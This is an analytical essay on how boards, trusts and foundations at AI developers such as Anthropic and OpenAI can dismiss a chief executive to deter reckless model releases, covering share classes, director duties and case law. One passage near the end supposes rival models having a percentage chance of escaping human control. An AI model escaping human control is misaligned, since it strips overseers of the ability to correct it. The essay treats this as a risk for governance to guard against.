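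SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has a similar structure to Meta's. In a 2016 ownership filing with the US communications regulator, it reported that Elon Musk held 54% of its equity and 78% of the votes. Those figures long predate its purchase of xAI and will have changed. At either company, a director whom the founder can remove can advise him or resign in protest. A resignation may embarrass the company, but it also opens a seat for a more agreeable director.

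A founder who controls the company can be cautious without fearing that a board or impatient investors will dismiss them for falling behind. Whether outsiders are safer then depends almost entirely on what the founder wants.

### What an expensive power still deters

If directors can make a dismissal last, the threat of it can still be useful even when carrying it out would do a lot of harm. Suppose they believe that replacing the chief executive would set the company's mission back by 40 units, counting resignations and lost funding. They would tolerate conduct that threatened to set the mission back by 30 units, but not conduct that threatened to set it back by 100. A chief executive who knows this has good reason to avoid the more harmful conduct.

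Dismissing an executive may also do less damage the worse the executive's conduct is. The employees who supported Altman were responding to a vague complaint about candour. Many of them might have refused to follow a chief executive who had hidden proof that a model was helping people build weapons, and Microsoft might have hesitated to offer that person a job. The damage could then fall from 40 to 10 just when the directors most need to act. This is a good reason to keep the power of dismissal even if directors almost never use it.

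But staff and investors have to be able to see that the conduct is extreme. Before anything has gone wrong, releasing a poorly tested model can look like ordinary commercial ambition, and experts inside the company may honestly disagree about the danger. In that case, the directors would have to bear the full 40.

The chief executive in this example is therefore free to do anything the directors expect to do less than 40 of damage. That could include cutting two weeks from a test, loosening a filter or moving safety researchers to product work. Ten such steps, each doing 5 of damage, would together do more harm than replacing the chief executive, but no single step would justify a dismissal. Directors can respond by judging the pattern, as OpenAI's directors did with Altman's candour, but a pattern takes time to establish and is harder to explain to the staff than a single outrageous act.

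A board that prepares to replace its chief executive can credibly threaten dismissal over less harmful conduct. If a ready successor and better contracts reduced the damage done by a replacement from 40 to 15, for example, the threat would become credible for conduct that would do 30 of damage. Directors would find it hardest to reduce the damage from a replacement when the chief executive was taking a risk that employees and investors wanted, such as an early launch just before a share sale.

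## Trusts and foundations that choose the directors

Some AI developers have a body that is supposed to protect the company's mission and can remove directors, but only the directors can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) for this purpose. At OpenAI, the nonprofit that used to run the whole organisation is now called the OpenAI Foundation and chooses the directors of the business. If the directors at either company tolerate a reckless chief executive, the trust or foundation has to replace enough of them to form a new majority, which then has to act.

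### Anthropic's 2023 design and its critics

Anthropic said in 2023 that the board would still choose the chief executive, while the trustees would elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees do this through Class T shares, a special class with no right to profits. According to Anthropic, the trustees own no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, was joining them.

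The trustees elect one another, so the designers gave stockholders a way to intervene in case the trustees go badly wrong. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and the size of the required supermajority would rise over time.

Critics soon argued that investors' ability to override the trustees might leave the trust powerless. The trust is meant to resist investors, so it would be of little use if they could abolish it the first time it did. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell how hard it would be to override the trustees.

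*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a later post on the forum LessWrong, answers part of this criticism. It found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares would require the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Any power to override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. The trust also appears to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which could limit its choice of directors. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the published documents whether the trust was powerless, as critics had argued.

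The trustees have also been slow to use the power they clearly have. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. But another of those directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties on the board unless he has a conflict of interest, so for at least four months he could settle most evenly divided votes. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat.

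### Five kinds of share

Anthropic is changing its structure as it prepares to sell shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock:

- Class A, for public investors, carries one vote per share.
- Class N, mainly for strategic business partners, has no votes except where the law requires them.
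- Class E, for employees other than the founders, has votes on a few matters and no right to profits.
- Class F consists of a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders.
- Class T, the trust's class, elects and removes a majority of the directors and has no general votes.

Only Anthropic's Class A shares are for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The company's amended prospectus, filed on 2 November, filled in most of the missing financial information, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

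Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live* that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven control it. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying a CNBC report, says the founders' control does not depend on how many ordinary shares they own, and issuing more shares will not dilute it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds the power alone. A chief executive at Anthropic who wanted the founders' protection would have to persuade three other founders.

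The table shows how the seven board seats change, assuming the board stays the same size. The names are the ones loops listed in early October.

| Seats | Directors | Who elects them before the offering | Who elects them afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The trust | The trust |
| Two | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | Shareholders generally, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders |
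| One | Yasmin Razavi | Holders of voting preferred shares | Shareholders generally, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders |

Delaware law normally lets only the class of shares that elected a director remove that director without cause. The trustees could therefore remove Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, but not Dario Amodei, and the founders could remove Razavi but not Hastings.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. She also chairs the board. The independent trust's voting power has therefore allowed a senior executive to help nominate directors, though the trustees still make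 the final choice for their own four seats.

Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust will then run Anthropic. But under Delaware law, shareholders can normally remove directors on a board divided this way only for cause, such as serious misconduct. To keep the right to remove a director simply for tolerating too much risk, the trustees would need an exception in the certificate of incorporation.

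### Counting the votes for a dismissal

Suppose that after the offering the trustees learn that the chief executive has hidden a bad test result and they want a dismissal. The three directors they did not choose refuse. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The trustees would have to go through several steps:

1. The trustees agree among themselves. The trust is meant to have five, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so this takes three votes if a simple majority is enough.
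2. They put their case to the four Class T directors. They cannot order these directors to vote for dismissal, because a director has to use his or her own judgement about what is right for the company.
3. Somebody calls a board meeting. The chair is the company's president, so the Class T directors may need to use whatever right the bylaws give them to call one without her.
4. The board votes.
5. If the vote fails, the trustees can replace any Class T director who opposed dismissal and try again.

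The outcome at step 4 depends on whether all four Class T seats are filled and whether the four directors agree.

| Situation | For | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four Class T directors favour dismissal | 4 | 3 | Dismissed |
| One Class T director disagrees | 3 | 4 | Stays |
| One Class T seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Stays |
| One Class T seat is empty and the chief executive leaves the meeting | 3 | 2 | Dismissed |

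The chief executive could not break a tie over his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest, but a tied motion fails anyway. An empty Class T seat could also let the other directors prevent a vote by staying away, because vacant seats normally still count when the quorum is calculated. A valid meeting therefore needs four directors, and the Class T directors can reach that number on their own only if all four of their seats are filled.

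Anthropic's trust now elects four of the company's seven directors. If all four are in place and agree, the founders cannot outvote them, and they could dismiss an executive in one afternoon. Four directors were also enough to dismiss Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023. That November, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. That assurance, at least about the dismissal itself, is harder to give now that the trust elects a majority of the board.

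Each of the four Class T directors who disagrees has to be replaced, which slows the process. If each is 80% likely to be persuaded and they decide independently, the chance that all four agree is about 41%. The trustees have to find replacements who are qualified, willing to join a board during a dispute and free of ties to rival companies. They can ask candidates what they think of the evidence, but a new director who has promised a vote in advance is hardly using independent judgement.

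A dismissed chief executive would also keep his seat on the board, because only the founders' majority could be sure of removing him. He would still see board papers and question his successor. Financial Express reports that each "continuing" founder has a vote in Founder LLC, so he might lose his, depending on how the company defines "continuing".

### Who can stop the trustees

The founders' 50.1% of the general vote does not apply to the Class T seats, so on its own it cannot keep the chief executive in office. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Overruling the trust is probably one of the few matters on which the employees' Class E shares have a vote.

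The combination of founders and employees recreates much of the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board. OpenAI's employees had no legal power in 2023 and had to persuade the directors to give in. At Anthropic, a similar campaign could end in a binding vote if at least four founders supported it. The trustees would do best to show staff their evidence early, since employees would be much less likely to vote to protect someone who had hidden a dangerous test result.

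In June, before the prospectus was public, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. Outside investors will have less influence over general matters after the offering, because all Class A shareholders together will have 49.9% of the votes. If the founders' votes count towards any such supermajority, outside investors will no longer be able to end the trust without them. That would protect the trustees from shareholders who wanted faster growth, but not from the founders, who include the chief executive and the president.

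Neither the trust nor the founders can easily rewrite the certificate of incorporation. Under Delaware law, the board normally has to propose an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and a class of shares votes separately on changes that would weaken its rights. The Class T directors could refuse to propose an amendment that weakened the trust, and the trustees could vote it down. The founders could block an amendment that gave the trust more power. But the trust's own terms may allow it to be overruled without an amendment.

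KSL reports that Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to an owner who does not support its mission. The directors would still have to follow the certificate's public benefit provisions, which limits what the new owner could tell them to do. But the new owner would still choose most of the board.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger on paper. Under the structure that the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and can replace any of them at any time. No founders hold a competing block of votes for board seats. If the Foundation's directors wanted a different chief executive, they could in principle replace the company's whole board with people who agreed.

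But when this structure took effect, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. He chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt model releases.

If the company's directors had refused to dismiss Altman over a reckless release, the Foundation could have removed them, but those same people would have cast nearly all of its votes. If they had changed their minds, they could have dismissed Altman themselves as company directors. Adding one or two more Foundation directors with no seat on the company's board would provide a second opinion, but they could not outvote the rest.

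The overlap gives the Foundation directors who attend the company's meetings, so they know far more about its decisions than trustees who rely on reports. They also don't need to persuade a separate board before acting. But anything that makes the company's directors reluctant to dismiss Altman, whether admiration, a lack of information or fear of losing the staff, will also affect the Foundation.

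The OpenAI Foundation is also less detached from the business than Anthropic's trustees are, because it owned roughly a quarter of OpenAI after the restructuring. How much it can spend on charitable work depends heavily on OpenAI's value, although its independent directors do not personally receive that money.

Changing OpenAI's arrangement might require more outside approval than changing Anthropic's. If the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, an observer quoted by Fortune would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the two attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. They could refuse, whereas Anthropic's founders would mainly need to persuade their own employees.

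### Novo Nordisk's board is replaced

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has used this kind of power at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy. It owns about 28% of the shares through a holding company but has about 77% of the votes, because some of its shares carry extra votes.

By 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. In May, after talks between its board and the Foundation, the company announced that Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen would step down as chief executive. When Mike Doustdar took over in August, the Foundation had obtained a new chief executive without removing any directors.

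The two boards then disagreed about the company's directors. The company's board wanted to add some new expertise and keep most of its members, while the Foundation wanted faster and wider change. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave. Shareholders elected the Foundation's candidates on 14 November. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the Foundation and had once been the company's chief executive.

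The seven directors didn't stand for re-election because they knew the Foundation had enough votes to defeat them. A count of formal removals would miss them, as it would miss chief executives who resign before a board can fire them.

The case also shows that a foundation can replace most of a board quickly. The Foundation had suitable candidates, a clear majority and a chair who knew the business. It did not face a staff revolt or a vote in which employees could overrule it.

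But the dispute was about commercial performance, and the Foundation had a large financial interest in reversing the fall in the share price. Investors also wanted the business to recover, even if some disliked the Foundation's methods. Novo Nordisk is therefore good evidence that a guardian will use its power when its mission and financial interests align, but weak evidence of what would happen when they conflict. Anthropic's trustees would probably face more resistance if they replaced directors to delay a profitable model.

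Sørensen's appointment also gave the Foundation a direct source of information about the company, but if the new strategy fails, the Foundation will have to judge the work of its own chair.

### Keeping guardians out of management's reach

The best argument for indirect removal is that it makes the guardians hard for a chief executive to influence. Hermalin and Weisbach's research suggests that a successful chief executive can bargain for friendlier directors when a seat opens. Anthropic's chief executive has less bargaining power when one of the trust's seats opens, because the trustees own no shares and do not depend on him for their posts.

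Directors chosen this way also have less to fear from disagreeing with the chief executive. Altman's opponents on OpenAI's board could have lost their majority if a director friendlier to him had replaced Toner. At Anthropic, neither the chief executive nor the founders' majority could remove a Class T director without the trustees, unless they first overruled the trust.

Distance from the company also keeps the trustees from becoming a second management team. They can judge the board's general approach to risk without arguing about every test, and they are less likely to grow attached to the company's plans because they did not help make them.

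Trustees who choose the directors learn about a bad decision later than the directors do, and can do less about it. Even OpenAI's directors, who met with Altman, had trouble finding out what he was doing. Trustees also depend on what the directors tell them, and directors who have tolerated a bad decision have little reason to report it. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust in advance of certain actions, including some transfers of sufficiently capable models. That gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but many safety decisions do not involve transferring a model.

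Replacing a director is also a clumsy response to one bad decision. Suppose a Class T director has sound views on security and finance but votes to allow a release that the trustees consider reckless. The trustees cannot delay the release themselves, so they must either accept the vote or replace the director and lose that person's judgement on everything else. A replacement who agrees with them about this release might still disagree about the next one.

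The earlier launch example shows roughly how much deterrence increases when trustees can replace the directors. In that example, directors dismissed the executive after 10% of discoveries, which created an expected penalty of only 5, against a gain of 10 from launching early. Now suppose trustees hear about half the cases in which the directors knew and did nothing, and in a fifth of those they install new directors, who dismiss the executive. This adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9 percentage points, to the chance of dismissal after a discovery, raising it from 10% to 19%. The expected penalty rises proportionally, to 9.5, which is still slightly too low to prevent the launch.

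The trustees may matter more through their effect on the existing directors. If fear of losing their seats makes directors 15% likely to act instead of 10%, the expected penalty rises to 11.75 and the executive waits. This is one reason to tell directors in advance what the trustees will not tolerate, since a director who doesn't know what would lead to replacement has little reason to vote differently.

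Choosing directors well is probably more useful than removing them, because a director who takes safety seriously will affect many decisions that the trustees never hear about. Anthropic says its trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trust's current directors have run Netflix and Novartis or, in Liddell's case, served in the White House. They may be good at recognising when a chief executive is misleading them, but they will need expert help to judge whether a model is safe.

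## Whose interests the directors must serve

A board may learn of a reckless decision and be able to make a dismissal last, but still think that the chief executive did what the company needed. Relying on dismissal therefore assumes that directors judge decisions by their safety. Whether they may or must do so depends partly on the kind of organisation, because directors of ordinary companies, charities and public benefit corporations (PBCs) have different duties.

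Suppose outside evaluators warn a developer's board that its new model could help criminals break into hospital computers, and recommend two more months of work on the safeguards. A rival will launch a similar model in three weeks, and investors will complete a funding round only if the company launches first. The directors estimate that waiting would cost the company 5 units in lost sales and worse funding terms. Releasing now has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company 100 units and outsiders 1,000, and the extra work would remove that risk. The expected cost of releasing now is therefore 2 units to the company and 20 to outsiders.

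### Ordinary companies

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must increase its long-term value for the shareholders. *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026) quotes a judgment that directors may consider other people's interests "only instrumentally", meaning as a way to benefit shareholders. On the figures above, they would release the model, because waiting costs the company 5 and saves it 2. The outsiders' 20 matters only if lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers would turn some of it into a loss for the company.

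In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that because most investors own shares in many companies, Meta's directors should consider the damage Meta does to the rest of the economy. Delaware's Court of Chancery disagreed, holding that directors serve shareholders as owners of that one company, even if the same people lose money on their other investments.

An ordinary board can still delay the release. If its directors honestly believe that an accident would cost the company 300, the expected loss is 6 and waiting is the better choice for shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, a court would not check the estimate. Directors face legal trouble mainly when they admit that they are not trying to benefit shareholders. In 2010 the people who controlled the classified advertising site Craigslist lost part of a case against eBay, a minority shareholder, because they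 had defended an anti-takeover measure as protecting the site's public-service culture.

The directors must delay the release if it would break the law, since they may not knowingly break the law for profit. Otherwise they are free to choose whether to delay. Any shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, but careful and honest directors would probably win whichever way they decided.

Directors have less freedom once they decide to sell the company. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 case, the board of an ordinary company that sells control has to seek the best price reasonably available. In April 2022 Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share for Twitter, about $44 billion, which was 38% more than the share price before he disclosed his stake. The directors first adopted a defence against him, then agreed to sell 11 days after he announced the offer. When technology shares fell and Musk tried to withdraw,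 the directors sued to make him complete the purchase.

A high offer does not oblige a board to sell, so Twitter's directors could have refused Musk's offer at the start. But once they chose to sell, they could consider what he might do to public debate only as far as it affected the price. Musk dismissed the chief executive when the sale closed in October, and about half the staff soon afterwards. An ordinary AI developer could be sold to a careless buyer in the same way, and the buyer would then choose the directors who judge its safety decisions.

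### Charities

OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit when they dismissed Altman in 2023, so they had no duty to earn investors a return. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) quotes the company's charter as saying that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Peregrine et al. note on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that nonprofit directors owe a duty to the mission even when it is as vague as benefiting humankind.

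A charity's directors may therefore give up the funding round for safety without having to argue that safety is profitable. If they conclude that an early release would do the mission more harm than good, they must delay it. But they can also decide in good faith that the mission needs the money, and a court would be reluctant to overrule them because the charity's broad purpose gives it little to measure their decisions against.

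The people the charity is meant to help usually can't sue. In Delaware, the attorney general represents them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Protecting their interests therefore depends on a few public officials who also supervise many other charities.

### Public benefit corporations

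Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Section 362 of Delaware's corporate statute requires a PBC to name a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation and to balance that benefit against other interests. Section 365, *Duties of directors* (2024), requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by what the company does, and the public benefit.

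The statute doesn't rank or weight these interests, so two boards could both balance them and reach opposite decisions. In the example, directors who counted losses to outsiders equally with losses to the company would compare an expected harm of 22 with a cost of 5, and wait. Directors who counted outsiders' losses at a tenth of that weight would compare 4 with 5, and release.

Section 365(b) treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook applied this protection in July 2026 to MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and urgently needed cash. Two of its lenders offered new money in a deal that would also turn their existing loans into shares, raising their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more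 than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

The shareholders who sued argued that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer. Cook dismissed the case, partly because this concerned only one of the interests the directors had to balance, and the shareholders had not alleged that the committee ignored the others. He compared the sound-judgment test to corporate waste, which normally means that a company got nothing for what it gave up. A board that delays a model to make it safer, or releases it to earn revenue, gets something in return, so it is likely to pass that test.

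The requirement to be informed is more useful. Cook's reasoning suggests that PBC directors must inform themselves about the people their decision affects as well as the money. If they released the model without reading the evaluators' warning, they might lose the protection of section 365(b). This gives them a reason to read the warning, but they can still release the model after reading and discussing it.

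A director who worked for an investor in the funding round might not be disinterested. Under another part of section 365, owning shares in the company does not alone disqualify a director.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need at least 2% of the stock or, at a listed company, stock worth $2 million, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. They can combine their holdings to reach the threshold. Under Section 365(b), as reproduced by Pocketlaw, directors owe no duty to the people affected or to the intended beneficiaries of the public benefit.

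Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made it far easier for shareholders to bring a claim, because they now need only $2 million of stock rather than 2% of the company, which is $20 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. Most shareholders who qualify will want revenue, but a wealthy person worried about AI could buy enough stock to sue over a future decision. Either kind of shareholder would then have to overcome the same protection for directors.

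| | Ordinary company | Charity | PBC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May directors delay the release for safety? | Yes, if they believe it benefits shareholders in the long run | Yes, if it serves the mission | Yes, even at shareholders' expense |
| Must they delay it? | Only if releasing would be illegal | Also if they conclude that releasing would harm the mission | Only if releasing would be illegal, once they have informed themselves and balanced the interests |
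| May they release it to secure the funding? | Yes | Only if the money serves the mission | Yes, after balancing the interests |
| Who can sue over the choice? | Any shareholder | Mainly the attorney general | Shareholders with enough stock |

PBC status makes a bigger difference when the company is for sale. Cook ruled that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price, because that would contradict their duty to balance shareholders' interests with those of others. A PBC board in Twitter's position could choose a lower bid from a more careful buyer.

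None of these duties prohibits directors from keeping a chief executive who risked other people's safety. A court will normally respect their decision to dismiss or keep the executive if they made it honestly and with care.

### OpenAI's rule for safety decisions

OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California replace the balancing of interests with a stricter rule for safety and security matters. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", in the words of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI wrote the rule into the company's certificate of incorporation. The rule also covers members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

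In *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring, called this rule the most important improvement, though it still thought the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. In the example, the directors would have to ignore the investors' return when deciding whether to release the model. A shareholder could hardly complain that they had neglected profit, because the certificate forbids them to consider it.

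But the rule does not require delay. A director may honestly believe that OpenAI can achieve its mission only if it has enough money to stay ahead, and may therefore still consider the funding round as a means of serving the mission. A director who mainly cares about the share price could give the same explanation for the same vote.

It can also be hard to tell when the rule applies, because the memorandum does not define a safety or security issue. A release that evaluators have called risky clearly raises such an issue, but the directors might treat moving researchers from safety work to a new product as ordinary budgeting, in which they can consider profit.

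In September 2026 CNA reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its latest model amid security concerns. This does not establish that the rule caused the cancellation, since executives can cancel a launch without instruction from the directors, either for safety reasons or because they fear what a failure would cost.

### What an attorney general can enforce

The California agreement is a contract, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available once a quarter.

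These officials can easily check whether OpenAI has kept its promises about structure. For example, the agreement required that within a year at least one more existing Foundation director, in addition to the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, be off the company's board. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and became a non-voting observer on the company's. His appointment added a Foundation director who was not on the company's board, though he was a new director rather than an existing one.

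An attorney general would find it much harder to prove that directors thought about money when they approved a release. The directors could leave the funding round out of the minutes or describe it as necessary to the mission. The agreement also does not require OpenAI to notify the attorney general before releasing a model, so the launch in the example could happen between two quarterly meetings.

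California's attorney general has other interests to protect. In the memorandum's first commitment, OpenAI agrees to keep its headquarters in California, and the opening paragraphs discuss jobs and tax revenue. An official who has negotiated for a company to stay in the state may hesitate to sue it over a delayed or premature launch.

An attempt at private enforcement failed in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit's work into a business. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims (Michigan Public, 2026).

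The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped in a breach, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The three-year time limit is a real obstacle for anyone trying to enforce a mission. Organisations usually drift from a mission gradually, and someone who waits until the drift is obvious may be too late to sue. The verdict did not, however, approve the restructuring or establish that donors can never enforce a mission.

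### Anthropic's permission to delay

Anthropic's directors have the usual PBC duty to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. The company's prospectus warns investors that the board may not resolve conflicts in favour of shareholders. It also says that pursuing the public benefit could lead Anthropic to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reports. Investors who bought shares after that warning will find it difficult to claim that the company betrayed them by delaying.

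The prospectus is less clear about who would order the delay. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement that the board make such release decisions. Even if the directors have the duty and the power to consider safety, they may learn of a release only after the executives have decided on it.

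In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, imagines a board majority chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust insisting on holding back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. He worries that the founders and employees could then "ally against the trustee" and neutralise its control rights. NPR reports that dissolving the trust takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders' votes, so a single founder who sided with the trustees could prevent that.

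The founders and employees would have a lot of money at stake in that dispute. NPR reports that each founder holds more than $20 billion and that employees together hold an estimated $232 billion in equity. If the delay cut the share price by 5%, each founder would lose at least $1 billion on paper. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so they should care less about the loss personally, but they may also have plans for how to use the money.

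Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only to a limited extent, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The same article reports that one of the trust's four directors cannot take or lose the seat without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control. NPR does not mention this condition, but if the article is right, the trustees can choose only three of the seven directors on their own.

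Tallarita and Gadinis both describe limits on directors who want to act. A board can also fail to act because its directors agree with the executives, and the trust's power to choose new directors helps only if the trustees disagree with the executives.

### If a less careful rival would launch anyway

Directors who care only about safety may still approve a risky release. They may reason that if the company waits, customers and investors will go to a rival that takes fewer precautions, and the world will be less safe. Anthropic's founders based their company on a related idea. According to Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, they believed that leading on safety required building advanced models, not just writing about them. A company that falls behind may also lose the researchers it needs for safety work and some of its influence over new laws.

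Delaying a release can increase harm if enough customers switch to a more harmful rival. Suppose that over a two-month delay, each customer would cause an average of 2 units of harm with the company's model and 3 with the rival's. With 100 customers, releasing now causes 200 units of harm. If the company waits and 80 of them switch to the rival while the others go without, the total is 240. If only 40 switch, it is 120. The delay reduces harm as long as fewer than 67 customers switch.

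Some dangers do not depend on how many people use a model. Suppose the rival's model has a 3% chance of escaping human control and the company's has a 2% chance, whatever their market shares. If the rival launches anyway, the company's release leaves the rival's 3% risk unchanged and raises the chance of at least one escape to about 4.9%.

Directors will often struggle to tell which of these situations they are in. They can't see the rival's safety tests, and most of what they hear about competitors comes from executives who want to launch. Every developer can also think it is the careful one. If two boards each approve a release because they expect the other to, both models go out early, even though both would have preferred to wait.

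The main objection to the argument is that a board can use it to excuse any decision. There will nearly always be a rival that somebody considers less careful, so a board that accepts the argument once can accept it for every later model. A lead makes the world safer only if the company eventually uses some of it to slow down. Parallax, an anonymous website, says that under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the company would stop only if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was material. Under such a rule, a developer in second place would never have to stop, and two developers that each believed the other was ahead would both continue.

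A board can make it harder for executives to misuse the argument that waiting would lose customers to a rival. It can ask them to name the rival, estimate how many customers would switch and say what evidence would persuade them to wait. It is best to get the last answer before the model is ready. If the executives can't describe any such evidence, the rival is probably not their real reason for refusing to wait.

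Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School give another reason why safety-minded directors might hold back. They argue in EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that people appointed to guard a company's mission can do too much as well as too little. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After a long fight, Unilever gave the partner a permanent right to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

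Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the directors who distrusted him left. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that overall safety seemed to have suffered. These are only two cases, and OpenAI's directors also made avoidable mistakes. But a director who knows about them may decide that a reckless release would harm the mission less than a failed attempt to punish it.

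Doubts like these weaken dismissal as a deterrent even when the board cares about safety. In the earlier launch example, directors who acted on 30% of the early launches they discovered created an expected penalty of 15, enough to prevent a launch worth 10. If the chief executive can persuade them half the time that a rival made the launch necessary, the expected penalty falls to 7.5, less than the launch is worth, so the chief executive launches.

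## Speed, and harm that cannot be undone

Firing a chief executive doesn't repair the harm a release has done, so the threat of dismissal protects outsiders from a reckless release only if it deters the executive beforehand. Whether it does depends partly on what the board punishes. Serious accidents are rare, so a board that acts only after one will almost never have a reason to fire anyone.

### A rare disaster

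Suppose a launch is worth 10 to the executive and has a 2% chance of causing harm worth 1,000 to other people. The expected harm is 20, twice what the executive gains. Suppose also that whenever harm occurs, the board finds out and dismisses the executive, who loses 100. The expected penalty is only 2, so the executive launches.

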